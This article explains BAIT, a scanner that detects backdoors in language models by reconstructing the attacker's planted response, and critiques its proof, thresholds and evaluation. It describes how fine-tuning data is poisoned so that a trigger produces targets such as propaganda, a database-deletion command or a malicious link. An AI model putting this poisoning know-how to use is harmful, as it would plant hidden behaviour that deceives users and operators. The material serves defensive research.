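# BAIT: detecting backdoors in language models by recovering the attacker's response

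## What is a backdoor in a language model, and why does searching for its trigger fail?

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only under a secret condition. This is usually the presence of a certain word or phrase in the prompt, called the trigger. The response that the attacker trained the model to give is called the target. Without the trigger the model answers normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Gu and colleagues first applied backdoor attacks to modern machine-learning classifiers in 2019. Language models give attackers more opportunity, because developers train them on text scraped from the public internet, where an attacker can publish poisoned documents.

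*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2025) introduced a scanner of the same name that judges whether a language model has a backdoor. Earlier scanners mostly searched for the trigger, but BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target response instead because of how language models produce text.

### How training ties a trigger to a target

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; one token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. In an example from Tao's lecture *Large Language Model Security* (Tao is one of BAIT's authors), a model that has just read "Utah" puts a probability of 0.51 on "Jazz", 0.21 on "Is" and 0.12 on a hyphen. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these single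 steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise this product over many pairs of prompts and responses. The developer does this by minimising a loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the step probabilities. A low loss therefore means that the model assigns the desired response a high probability.

An attacker can exploit this by altering the training data. Shen and colleagues mainly study attacks during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, because attackers can reach that stage most easily. The attacker takes $M$ of the $N$ training pairs, inserts the trigger into their prompts and replaces their responses with the target. The fraction $M/N$ is the poison rate. The training loss then has one term for the untouched pairs, which keeps the model useful and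 inconspicuous, and another for the altered pairs, which teaches the model to produce the target whenever the trigger is present.

The paper's running example is political propaganda. When asked whom to vote for in the 2024 election, the backdoored model replies that this is a personal decision. But when the question comes from "an Asian immigrant" and contains the tag "#election24#", it answers "Micheal [sic]! He is the best!" The trigger is the combination of "Asian" and the tag. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) designed this kind of backdoor, which activates only when every part of the trigger is present, in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In a second example from *BAIT*, a model has access to a news database, and the characters "cf cf" in a request for a summary make it issue a command that deletes the database's contents.

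The defender has about 20 clean prompts, no poisoned examples, and no knowledge of the trigger, the target or the length of either. Their access to the model is soft-label black-box, meaning they see its probabilities for the next token but not its weights or its gradients (the derivatives that indicate how a small change would raise or lower the loss). Assuming that the target stays the same for every prompt helps the defender a good deal, but it excludes backdoors that insert a different flaw into each piece of code a user requests.

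### Trigger inversion on classifiers

The established way to find a backdoor is trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that acts as the trigger. It was developed on classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers, where a backdoor might make a face-recognition model identify anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. The scanner treats each label in turn as the possible target and searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign that label to inputs from all the other labels. According to slides from Duke University, the attacker's label in a backdoored model needs an abnormally small change compared with the rest.

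The same procedure can be used on text classifiers. Tao's example is a sentiment classifier with two labels, positive and negative, in which an attacker has made "cf" a trigger for "negative". One search per label is enough. The search for "positive" returns a string of gibberish, and the search for "negative" returns "cf". Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, tested a method of this type on about 1,700 text-processing models. Retraining backdoored models with the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate, the share of inputs that the trigger diverts to the target, from 0.987 to 0.058.

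A string that works does not prove there is a backdoor, though, because such strings can exist for clean classifiers too. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Putting the single word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model answer "contradiction" in 99.43% of the cases where the sentence did follow, even though the model had no backdoor. Trigger inversion therefore relies on the search succeeding much more easily for the attacker's label than for other labels, and more easily in a backdoored model than in a clean one. A scanner can feasibly make that comparison with two labels, or even a few hundred.

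### Why free text breaks the method

A language model outputs a sequence of tokens rather than a label from a fixed list, and any sequence could be the target. LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model that Shen and colleagues used in many of their experiments, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. "Micheal! He is the best!" is seven tokens long, so even a defender who knew the length would face $32{,}000^7$ candidates, or about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$. Going through them at a billion per second would take around $10^{15}$ years, and the defender would have to run a separate trigger search for each one.

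Suppose that the defender did know the target $a$. The task would then be to find a trigger $b$ that minimises

$$L(a, b) = \sum_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{m} -\log P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1},\, x_i \oplus b)$$

where $x_i \oplus b$ is the $i$-th clean prompt with the trigger inserted. Shen and colleagues see three obstacles even here.

One reason the search fails is that tokens are discrete. An optimiser can change an image slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, but no token lies halfway between "cat" and "cut". The model does convert tokens into vectors of numbers, and an optimiser can move through that continuous space, but it tends to end up at points that correspond to no token. Because training only covers the vectors of real tokens, the model's behaviour between them is largely undefined, as Shen, Liu and colleagues noted in their work on text classifiers, and many of those points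 give a deceptively low loss.

The trigger must also work on every prompt. That is harder than finding a string that extracts a given output from one prompt, which is what most automated jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safety training) do. The BAIT paper slightly overstates this contrast. It cites *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) as an example of prompt-specific attacks, but that work also optimised single suffixes to work across many prompts. Those suffixes, however, only had to make the model begin by agreeing to whatever the user had asked, whereas a backdoor trigger has to produce one fixed text regardless of the question. Wallace and colleagues considered that impossible with a strong language model, because it will continue the user's input sensibly, so they settled for outputs with similar content.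 In a backdoored model such a string does exist, because the attacker trained it in, but the defender still has to find it.

Finally, the trigger has to satisfy many objectives at once, one for each token of the target. Each token the model generates depends on the ones before it, so one wrong token early on can make the rest of the response diverge from the target.

A competition in 2023 shows what happens when the defender gets the targets for free. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the task. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 targets. Participants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The scoring used BLEU, a measure of word overlap between two texts that runs from 0 to 1:

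$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences in the candidate text that also occur in the reference text, and BP is a penalty for candidates that are too short. The winning team's strings made the model produce the intended text almost perfectly, with a BLEU of 0.987. The strings scored 0.167 for resemblance to the real triggers, while random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14 to 0.17.

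Forcing a known target was therefore easy, and it revealed almost nothing about what the attacker had planted. This partly contradicts the claim that the search is hard even with a known target, but the competition did not require a string to work across different prompts. Without that requirement, success is weak evidence of a backdoor, since Zou and colleagues got Vicuna, an ordinary open chat model, to produce 88 out of 100 specified harmful strings exactly. Requiring one trigger to work across prompts makes the search difficult, but it also distinguishes a backdoor from the general weakness of language models to odd inputs.

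### Searching for trigger and target together

Nobody can try every target, so Shen and colleagues tried to optimise the trigger and the target together. They reasoned that the true trigger makes the model give the same response to every prompt. An optimiser might therefore search for a string that makes the responses match, and take the shared response as the target.

The search runs in phases, one per target token. In phase $t$ the optimiser changes the trigger $b$ to reduce a loss with two parts:

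$$L_t(b) = \sum_{i \neq j} \text{KL}\left(P_i^t \,\|\, P_j^t\right) + \sum_{i} \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} -\log P(\hat a_k \mid \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{k-1},\, x_i \oplus b)$$

$P_i^t$ is the model's probability distribution for the $t$-th response token on prompt $i$, given the trigger and the target tokens chosen so far. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first sum therefore rewards agreement between prompts, and with 20 prompts it has 380 terms. The second sum favors triggers that still produce the tokens $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1}$ from earlier phases, since a change that helps with the fifth token could easily undo the first four. At the end of the phase, the token with the highest total probability across the prompts becomes $\hat a_t$, and the next phase begins.

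Agreement among responses is an imperfect sign of a backdoor. Zou and colleagues mention that an added phrase such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" can override the user's request, and such a phrase would make even a clean model's responses similar. In the experiments, however, the search failed well before this could become a problem.

Minimising the loss takes an optimiser that can cope with discrete text. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing ones, of which only DBS was designed for finding backdoors:

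- UAT (Universal Adversarial Triggers), from Wallace and colleagues, starts with a dummy word such as "the", repeated, and keeps swapping in the tokens that the gradient predicts will lower the loss most.
- GBDA, from Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimises a table of probabilities over tokens instead of one fixed text, then draws texts from it.
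- DBS, from Shen, Liu and colleagues, works on weighted blends of all tokens, gradually forces each blend towards a single token, and loosens it again when the search gets stuck.
- PEZ, from Wen, Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keeps continuous vectors but computes each gradient at the nearest real tokens.
- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from Zou and colleagues, uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps at every position, tests a random batch of them exactly and keeps the best.

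Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the target "animal cruelty is a normal and acceptable practice". They then ran the optimisers GCG, PEZ, UAT and DBS for ten phases of 100 iterations each. The loss fluctuated, especially between phases; with PEZ it peaked around iterations 200 and 500. After 1,000 iterations, all four methods had settled at a loss near 4.5, far above the 0.1 that the true trigger and target give. None recovered the trigger or the target. The team suspects that each additional target token makes the loss more rugged, until the gradients no longer help guide the search.

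This test used one model with one planted pair, and a longer run or a better schedule might have worked better. The team therefore ran all five methods on a larger collection of models, searching for triggers of 10 tokens and targets of 20. They used the attack success rate of the recovered trigger as a suspicion score. Almost every model, backdoored or not, scored zero when only exact reproductions of the recovered target counted, so they counted partial matches using BLEU instead.

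BAIT judges such scores by ROC-AUC, the chance that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1, wherever the defender sets the alarm threshold. The five methods averaged about 0.61, so they ranked about 61 of every 100 such pairs correctly. This is strong evidence against using these optimisers with this loss, but it does not show that triggers in language models are unrecoverable. Work on recovering them continued after BAIT, including in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

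## How does BAIT recover the planted response without the trigger?

Training on a fixed target teaches a model more than the attack requires, because the model learns to predict each target token from the ones before it as well as from the prompt. Tao explains this with the propaganda example. The model learns to answer "Micheal! He is the best!" when the prompt contains the trigger, but it also learns to write "!" after "Micheal", "He" after "!", and so on. A defender who puts "Micheal" at the start of the model's answer to an ordinary question may therefore get the rest of the target without any trigger.

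A backdoor attack on a language model links the target tokens to one another as well as to the secret trigger, and a defender can look for those links in the output. The defender then only has to search over possible first tokens, of which LLaMA2-7B has 32,000, instead of $32{,}000^7$ candidates. This doesn't work for image classifiers, because there the attack only links the trigger to a single label.

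### The lower bound

Shen and colleagues formalise the idea in their Theorem 4.4. Let $Q(t)$ be the probability that the model gives the $t$-th target token when its response already begins with the $t-1$ tokens before it, averaged over prompts $X$ from the training set:

$$Q(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(a_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, X)\right]$$

For every step $t$ from 2 to $m$, the theorem gives a lower bound:

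$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\, \alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\, \dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the number of tokens in the target. For simplicity, clean responses have the same length.
- $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate.
- $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- $\alpha$ is the average probability of the whole target when the trigger is present, so it measures how well the attack works.
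- $\beta$ is the average probability of the whole correct response on clean training examples.

The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least, approximately". The bound is approximate partly because it assumes the model learns every token of a response equally well, so that each target token has probability $\alpha^{1/m}$ and each clean token $\beta^{1/m}$. The team checked this assumption on 2,000 randomly chosen training examples. In a backdoored LLaMA2-7B, every target token had a probability of about 1, as assumed. The clean tokens' probabilities ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, compared with an assumed 0.81, but $\beta$ has very little effect on the bound.

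For one backdoored LLaMA3-8B, the values were $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $m = 10$ and $|V| = 128{,}257$. The right-hand term of the denominator is then about $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, and the bound at the second and tenth tokens is

$$Q(2) \gtrsim \frac{0.00915}{0.00978 + 0.0000013} \approx 0.94, \qquad Q(10) \gtrsim \frac{0.00640}{0.00818 + 0.0000013} \approx 0.78$$

Without the tiny term, $\varepsilon$ cancels and the bound becomes $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, so it depends almost entirely on how well the attack works. The poison rate would start to matter only at around one altered example in 700,000.

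Almost no clean response begins with "Micheal". By Bayes' rule, a training response that begins that way almost certainly comes from a poisoned example, even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned, so the rest of the response is predictable.

A probability above one half also guarantees that the target token is more likely than every other token. With a ten-token target, the bound stays above one half at every step if $\alpha$ is above about 0.53. Given the right first token, a defender could then rebuild the target by repeatedly taking the token with the highest average probability. The theorem gives no bound for the first token, so the defender has to try every possible first token.

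### Problems with the proof

The conference's reviewers called the theoretical analysis "mostly rigorous", and it does have gaps, the biggest of which is in its use of Bayes' rule. Shen and colleagues start with a probability $\varepsilon$ that the trigger is present, whatever the prompt, and update it as target tokens appear. But the prompt determines whether the trigger is present, so for a clean prompt the probability is zero, and no number of target tokens can raise it.

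With that correction, the proof gives no guarantee for clean prompts, and the bound falls to about $\varepsilon\,\alpha^{1/m}$, which is less than 0.01 for the LLaMA3-8B model. The published bound requires assuming that the trigger's absence no longer affects the model's output once the response has begun. That assumption is most of what the theorem was supposed to prove, and an attacker can try to train the model so that it fails.

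The proof also spreads leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary, which makes the target's first token extremely rare in clean responses. That is reasonable for "Micheal" but not for a common opening such as "We". If the first token has a natural probability of 0.01, then even a perfect attack ($\alpha = 1$) at a poison rate of 1% gives

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.50$$

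At a poison rate of 0.1%, the result is about 0.09, so the poison rate does matter when the target response begins with common words. It should matter less after the first few tokens, because few clean responses begin with a phrase like "We have kidnapped".

There is also a slip in the algebra, but it is repairable. Let $A$ be the probability of the first $t$ target tokens when the trigger is present. Let $D$ be the probability of the first $t-1$ target tokens, with weight $\varepsilon$ on the case with the trigger and $1-\varepsilon$ on the case without it. The proof needs a lower bound on the average of $A/D$, and Shen and colleagues take this ratio to lie between 0 and 1. In fact it can reach $1/\varepsilon$, or 100 at a poison rate of 1%. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same result without that step:

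$$\mathbb{E}[A]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[A/D]\cdot\mathbb{E}[AD] \le \mathbb{E}[A/D]\cdot\mathbb{E}[D]$$

The last part holds because $A$ is at most 1. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[D]$ yields the bound that the proof needs.

### Measurements on backdoored models

The proof assumes a lot, so the evidence for BAIT comes mainly from measurements. Shen and colleagues took four backdoored models, appended the target's opening tokens to each training prompt, and recorded the probability of the next target token. The last column below is the theorem's bound at the final token, calculated from the other values.

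| Model | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Poison rate | Target length | Bound at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.99 | 0.18 | 5% | 9 | 0.99 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.80 | 0.15 | 1% | 10 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1% | 9 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.00 | 0.68 | 10% | 9 | 1.00 |

In the three models with $\alpha$ of 0.99 or more, the measured probabilities closely matched the bound, so they were close to 1. In LLaMA3-8B, they diverged from the bound at later tokens. According to the paper, measured values can fall below the bound because the bound's assumptions may not hold in practice.

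At most 10% of the training prompts contained the trigger, so they could add no more than 0.1 to the average. An average probability near 1 must therefore come mostly from clean prompts. This is direct evidence that these models continued the target without the trigger, which the proof had only assumed. The evidence covers four models trained on one dataset, each with a target whose wording was fixed.

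Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) provide some outside evidence in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. They planted a security flaw in CodeLlama, a model that writes code, by poisoning 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 training examples. They then added the first token of the flawed code to 20 clean prompts. Their scanner, which compares the structure of the generated code, recovered the target even at poison rates where the attack rarely worked. So the links between target tokens can form before the trigger becomes reliable.

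BAIT did less well on poisoned code models. It recovered the target in only 36 of 84 when Yan and colleagues gave it the correct first token. The property seems much less dependable when the planted text can vary in detail, as code does from one file to the next.

### The search

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a target. For each one it goes through these steps:

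1. Add the token after each of the 20 clean prompts, as the start of the model's response.
2. Get the model's next-token probabilities for each prompt and average them.
3. Calculate the self-entropy of the averaged probabilities, which measures how spread out they are.
4. If the self-entropy is at most 0.5, take the most probable token. If it is between 0.5 and 1.0, compare the top five tokens by looking one step ahead. If it is 1.0 or more, drop this first token and move on to the next.
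5. Add the chosen token to every prompt and repeat from step 2, until the model ends its response or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.

Averaging across prompts separates a planted response from an ordinary one. Suppose the first token is "Click" and the prompts ask about national parks, a simple meal for children and the latest news. A clean model continues differently each time, perhaps with "to explore the natural wonders" or "for a fun and simple meal idea", so the averaged probabilities are spread across many tokens. A model with a planted advertisement for a malicious link continues with the link after all three prompts, so one token dominates the average.

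Self-entropy puts a number on this difference:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the average probability of token $v$ at step $t$. Self-entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, a self-entropy below 0.5 requires the top token to have a probability of at least 0.61, and one below 1.0 requires at least 0.37.

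To look ahead, BAIT tentatively adds each of the top five tokens and runs the model for one more step. It keeps the token whose best continuation has the highest average probability. This helps BAIT avoid missing a target token that is slightly less probable than another at one step but leads to a very predictable continuation. Always taking the top token missed some backdoors in the team's tests, and looking ahead at every step was slow, so BAIT uses self-entropy to decide when to look ahead. According to Yan and colleagues, BAIT saves further time by running a short warm-up on the candidates and extending only the promising ones to full length.

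BAIT then has to judge each finished sequence. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, the BAIT team describes the test as checking whether the top token's probability exceeds the theorem's bound at every step. A defender cannot calculate that bound, however, because $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ are unknown. BAIT instead uses the Q-SCORE, the average probability of the tokens in the recovered sequence $\hat a$ of length $n$:

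$$\text{Q-SCORE}(\hat a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{t=2}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[P(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1}, X)\right]$$

The sum leaves out the first token, which BAIT supplied itself, and includes the marker that ends the response. This differs slightly from the two formulas that Shen and colleagues published. One counts the first token, and the other leaves it out of the sum but still divides by the full length $n$. With either formula, even a perfectly predictable sequence of 20 tokens could hardly score above 0.95. The team reports scores as high as 0.999, so the program presumably averages over only the predicted tokens.

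BAIT takes the highest Q-SCORE over all first tokens as the model's score and flags the model as backdoored if that score exceeds 0.9. This threshold does not follow from the theorem, which only concerns models that have a backdoor. A clean model can also assign very high probability to the continuation of a stock phrase or boilerplate, so only tests can show whether clean models stay below 0.9.

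### An example where the top token is wrong

Shen and colleagues illustrate the look-ahead with a backdoored LLaMA2-7B whose target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Given "We" and 20 clean prompts, the model assigned an average probability of 0.26 to "are" and 0.17 to "have", the correct next token. A search that always takes the top token therefore chose "are" and produced the opening of a job advertisement for a web developer. That text had a Q-SCORE of only 0.37, and the search missed the backdoor.

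Looking one step ahead changes BAIT's choice from "are" to "have", because the most probable token after "We are" is "looking", at only 0.17, while the most probable after "We have" is "kidnapped", at 0.99. From there, the correct token ranks first at every step. The low probability of "have" still reduces the score. If each word were one token and all the later tokens had a probability of 0.99, the Q-SCORE would be about 0.91, barely enough to flag the model.

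The team blames the small number of prompts for the initial error. They estimated the probability of "have" after "We" on ten random groups of training examples at each group size. With 20 examples per group, the estimate ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. With 300, it settled at 0.68, which would have ranked "have" first.

Small samples probably don't explain all of that spread. If the true average is 0.68, the chance that 20 independent random draws average 0.16 or less is under 1 in 40,000, by Hoeffding's inequality. Either the draws were not independent or something else was affecting the estimates.

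The self-entropy in this example is also inconsistent with the algorithm. Shen and colleagues give it as 0.65, within the range where BAIT looks ahead. But if the two most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.17, no other token can exceed 0.17, so the self-entropy must be at least 1.7. BAIT would then drop "We" and never find the target. With base-10 logarithms, the minimum would be about 0.75, which is still too high.

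One possible explanation is that the program calculates the self-entropy for each prompt separately and then averages the results. This gives a lower value when the model is confident on each prompt but favours different tokens on different prompts. The README for Shen and colleagues' code covers installation and use but not this calculation.

The exact thresholds may not matter much for finding backdoors. In 50 trials on backdoored models, Shen and colleagues drew the settings at random, with the upper self-entropy threshold anywhere from 2 to 5, and 47 still gave a Q-SCORE above 0.9. The trials included no clean models, so they don't show whether looser thresholds would cause more false alarms.

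## How accurate and how costly was BAIT in its authors' tests?

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, some backdoored and some clean. They used 122 for the main comparison with other methods, 20 to see whether BAIT still works on larger models, 8 to test it against four other kinds of attack, and 3 OpenAI models available to them only through the company's online interface.

### The models and their backdoors

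Of the 122 models, 12 came from TrojAI, the US government programme. The team made the other 110 by fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on Alpaca or Self-Instruct, two public sets of instructions with example responses. Half of the 122 models had a backdoor.

The team planted its backdoors with the composite attack of Huang, Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the triggers, which were pairs of sentences of up to ten words. The backdoor activates only when one sentence appears in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the other appears in the user's message. The training data also included prompts with only one of the sentences, matched with normal responses, to teach the model to ignore either sentence alone. The target responses were texts of 5 to 20 words from the 2023 trojan detection competition. Poison rates ranged from 1% to 10%,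 and training lasted one to four passes over the data.

### Accuracy in the main comparison

The five rival methods are the optimisers that search for trigger and target together. They flagged a model if the recovered trigger's success rate exceeded 0.5, while BAIT used its Q-SCORE threshold of 0.9. In the table, precision is the share of flagged models that had a backdoor, and recall is the share of backdoored models that the method flagged. Each figure is an average over eight groups of models, one for each combination of base model and dataset.

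| Method | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 794 |
| DBS | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1,135 |
| GBDA | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 977 |
| GCG | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1,051 |
| UAT | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1,903 |
| PEZ | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 895 |

BAIT made two errors on the 122 models. Its recall on the Gemma-7B group was 0.9, so it missed one of the ten backdoored models. Its precision on the Mistral-7B models trained on Self-Instruct was 0.83, so it flagged one clean model along with the five backdoored ones. It classified every model in the other six groups correctly.

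One false alarm among 61 clean models is a good result, but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to about 9%. The false-alarm rate matters because most of the models a defender scans will probably be clean. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a rate of 1 in 61 would produce about 16 false alarms for every real backdoor.

BAIT also recovered most of the planted text. On 20 randomly chosen backdoored models, its recovered targets had an average BLEU score above 0.8 against the true ones, while the best competing method scored about 0.2.

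### Was the comparison fair?

The five rival methods had the advantage of using the models' gradients, which BAIT did not use. But none of them was built to find backdoors in models that generate free text, and Shen and colleagues ran them all with the same joint-search loss for 1,000 iterations. The comparison therefore shows that BAIT beats one kind of joint search, run with five different optimisers.

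The competing methods did especially badly on Self-Instruct. GCG and GBDA flagged every model trained on it, clean or not. This happened in 11 of the 15 combinations of the five methods and three base models. A threshold of 0.5 clearly failed to separate clean models from backdoored ones there, although the team reports that other settings gave no better results.

There is also a problem with the ROC-AUC figures. According to the paper, they come from the raw scores and so do not depend on a threshold. But in all 42 results for the team's own models, the printed figure equals the average of two shares: the backdoored models that the method flagged and the clean models that it passed. For BAIT on Gemma-7B, for example, these shares are 0.9 and 1.0, and the printed ROC-AUC is 0.95. (The match requires 11 clean LLaMA2-7B models and 9 clean Gemma-7B models in the Alpaca groups, where the paper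 gives 10 of each.)

The team therefore probably calculated ROC-AUC after turning the scores into yes-or-no decisions. With that method, a scanner that flags every model gets 0.5, even if it gives every backdoored model a higher score than every clean one. The other scanners' average of 0.61 measures their decisions at one threshold, and their raw scores might rank the models better or worse. The gap in BLEU scores is stronger evidence for BAIT because it does not depend on a detection threshold.

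### Larger models and other attacks

BAIT correctly classified all 20 larger models, which were three backdoored and two clean versions each of LLaMA2-70B, LLaMA3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma2-27B. The team again used the composite attack and Alpaca.

The team made one backdoored and one clean model for each of the four further attacks. Instruction Backdoor made a translation model refuse to translate when the prompt contained "cf". TrojanPlugin hides a backdoor in an add-on to a model, BadAgent attacks models that carry out tasks as agents, and BadEdit changes a model's weights directly. The backdoored models had Q-SCOREs of 0.944, 0.912, 0.920 and 0.922 respectively, so BAIT detected all four. The clean models scored between 0.231 and 0.567.

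The lowest score among the four backdoored models was only 0.012 above the 0.9 threshold, and one model per attack is too few to estimate a detection rate. Any threshold between 0.57 and 0.91 would have separated these eight models, so 0.9 may be too strict. But a clean Mistral-7B model scored above 0.9 in the main comparison, and a lower threshold could cause more false alarms.

The translation example also shows that a planted response can resemble a normal one. The target was "Sorry, I cannot help you.", and BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that". Many clean chat models would complete a refusal like this predictably. The one clean model in this test scored 0.567, but it was trained for translation.

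### The OpenAI models and the access BAIT needs

Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. Each training set had 200 Alpaca examples, of which they poisoned 20. The interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, which is usually enough to recognise a planted target because one token then has nearly all the probability. The team took the first tokens from LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary.

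BAIT flagged all three backdoored models, with Q-SCOREs of 0.992 to 0.999. The target in davinci-002 was an advertisement for a malicious link, and the target in gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 was a command that deletes a database. BAIT recovered both exactly. The target in babbage-002 was "Micheal! He is the best!", but BAIT recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!". This wrong text still had a Q-SCORE of 0.992, so a high score does not guarantee an accurate reconstruction. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored well below the threshold.

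A scan like this needs next-token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a token the defender chooses. It also needs many requests, since trying 32,000 first tokens on 20 prompts would take 640,000 requests for the first step alone. The paper gives no running time or price for the OpenAI scans.

This access is harder to get with OpenAI's newer models. An error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reads that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". Some models provide them when they answer without reasoning first. A developer in another forum thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them in January 2026 by switching reasoning off, and an example in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* requests the top 20 from GPT-4.1 nano. Google's interface may be more restrictive. A developer in *Get logprobs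 at output token level* reports refusals for nearly every Gemini model they tried, although their example uses the old Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Choosing the first token can also be difficult. It was easy with babbage-002 and davinci-002, which continue whatever text they receive through OpenAI's Completions interface. But in 2023 OpenAI labelled that interface "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models on it. Chat interfaces normally start a new reply after the user's message, and the paper does not explain how the team supplied the first token to gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a chat model.

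Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat these scans. The forum thread *Deprecation notice* lists shutdown dates in September and October 2026 for all three models and their fine-tuned versions. OpenAI is also closing the fine-tuning service. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. BAIT is therefore most practical for a defender who can download and run the model, or for a company that hosts it.

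### Running time

BAIT tries every possible first token, so it takes longer to scan models with larger vocabularies. The table shows the average scan times for the models trained on Alpaca.

| Base model | Tokens in vocabulary | BAIT (seconds) | Five rivals (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 290 | 730–1,813 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 357 | 758–1,886 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 1,013 | 795–1,996 |
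| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 2,395 | 825–2,073 |

The time per first token hardly changes, at 8 to 11 milliseconds for all four. The rivals run a fixed number of iterations, so vocabulary size affects them much less. BAIT was more efficient than its rivals only on the two models with small vocabularies, although Shen and colleagues describe it as consistently more efficient. It was slower than all five rivals on Gemma-7B, and slower than four of them on the LLaMA3-8B models trained on Self-Instruct. The team notes that newer open models tend to have larger vocabularies, which makes BAIT's slowness on such models a growing problem.

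Scan time also depends on model size. Scans of the larger models took from about 53 minutes (3,207 seconds) for Mixtral-8x7B to about 95 minutes (5,721 seconds) for Gemma2-27B. BAIT tests each first token separately, so a defender could shorten a scan by dividing the tokens among several machines.

These times would be much longer without the self-entropy rule, which decides when BAIT looks ahead and when it abandons a first token. The team measured the rule's effect by comparing three versions of the search on ten models from each dataset, half of them backdoored.

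| Search | ROC-AUC, Alpaca | Seconds, Alpaca | ROC-AUC, Self-Instruct | Seconds, Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the top token | 0.70 | 1,949 | 0.80 | 1,252 |
| Always look ahead | 1.00 | 3,076 | 1.00 | 3,442 |
| Let self-entropy decide | 1.00 | 538 | 1.00 | 693 |

The gain in accuracy comes from looking ahead. The self-entropy rule keeps that gain and makes the search five to six times faster than looking ahead at every step. The search is also faster than always taking the top token, because BAIT drops most unpromising first tokens early instead of extending them to full length. But with only five backdoored models per dataset, the test could easily have missed a small loss of accuracy from dropping first tokens early.

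### The TrojAI competition

Shen and colleagues designed all the tests above. The 12 TrojAI models in the main comparison came from round 19 of an outside competition. NIST, the US standards agency, built the models and ran the competing teams' programs on a hidden test set.

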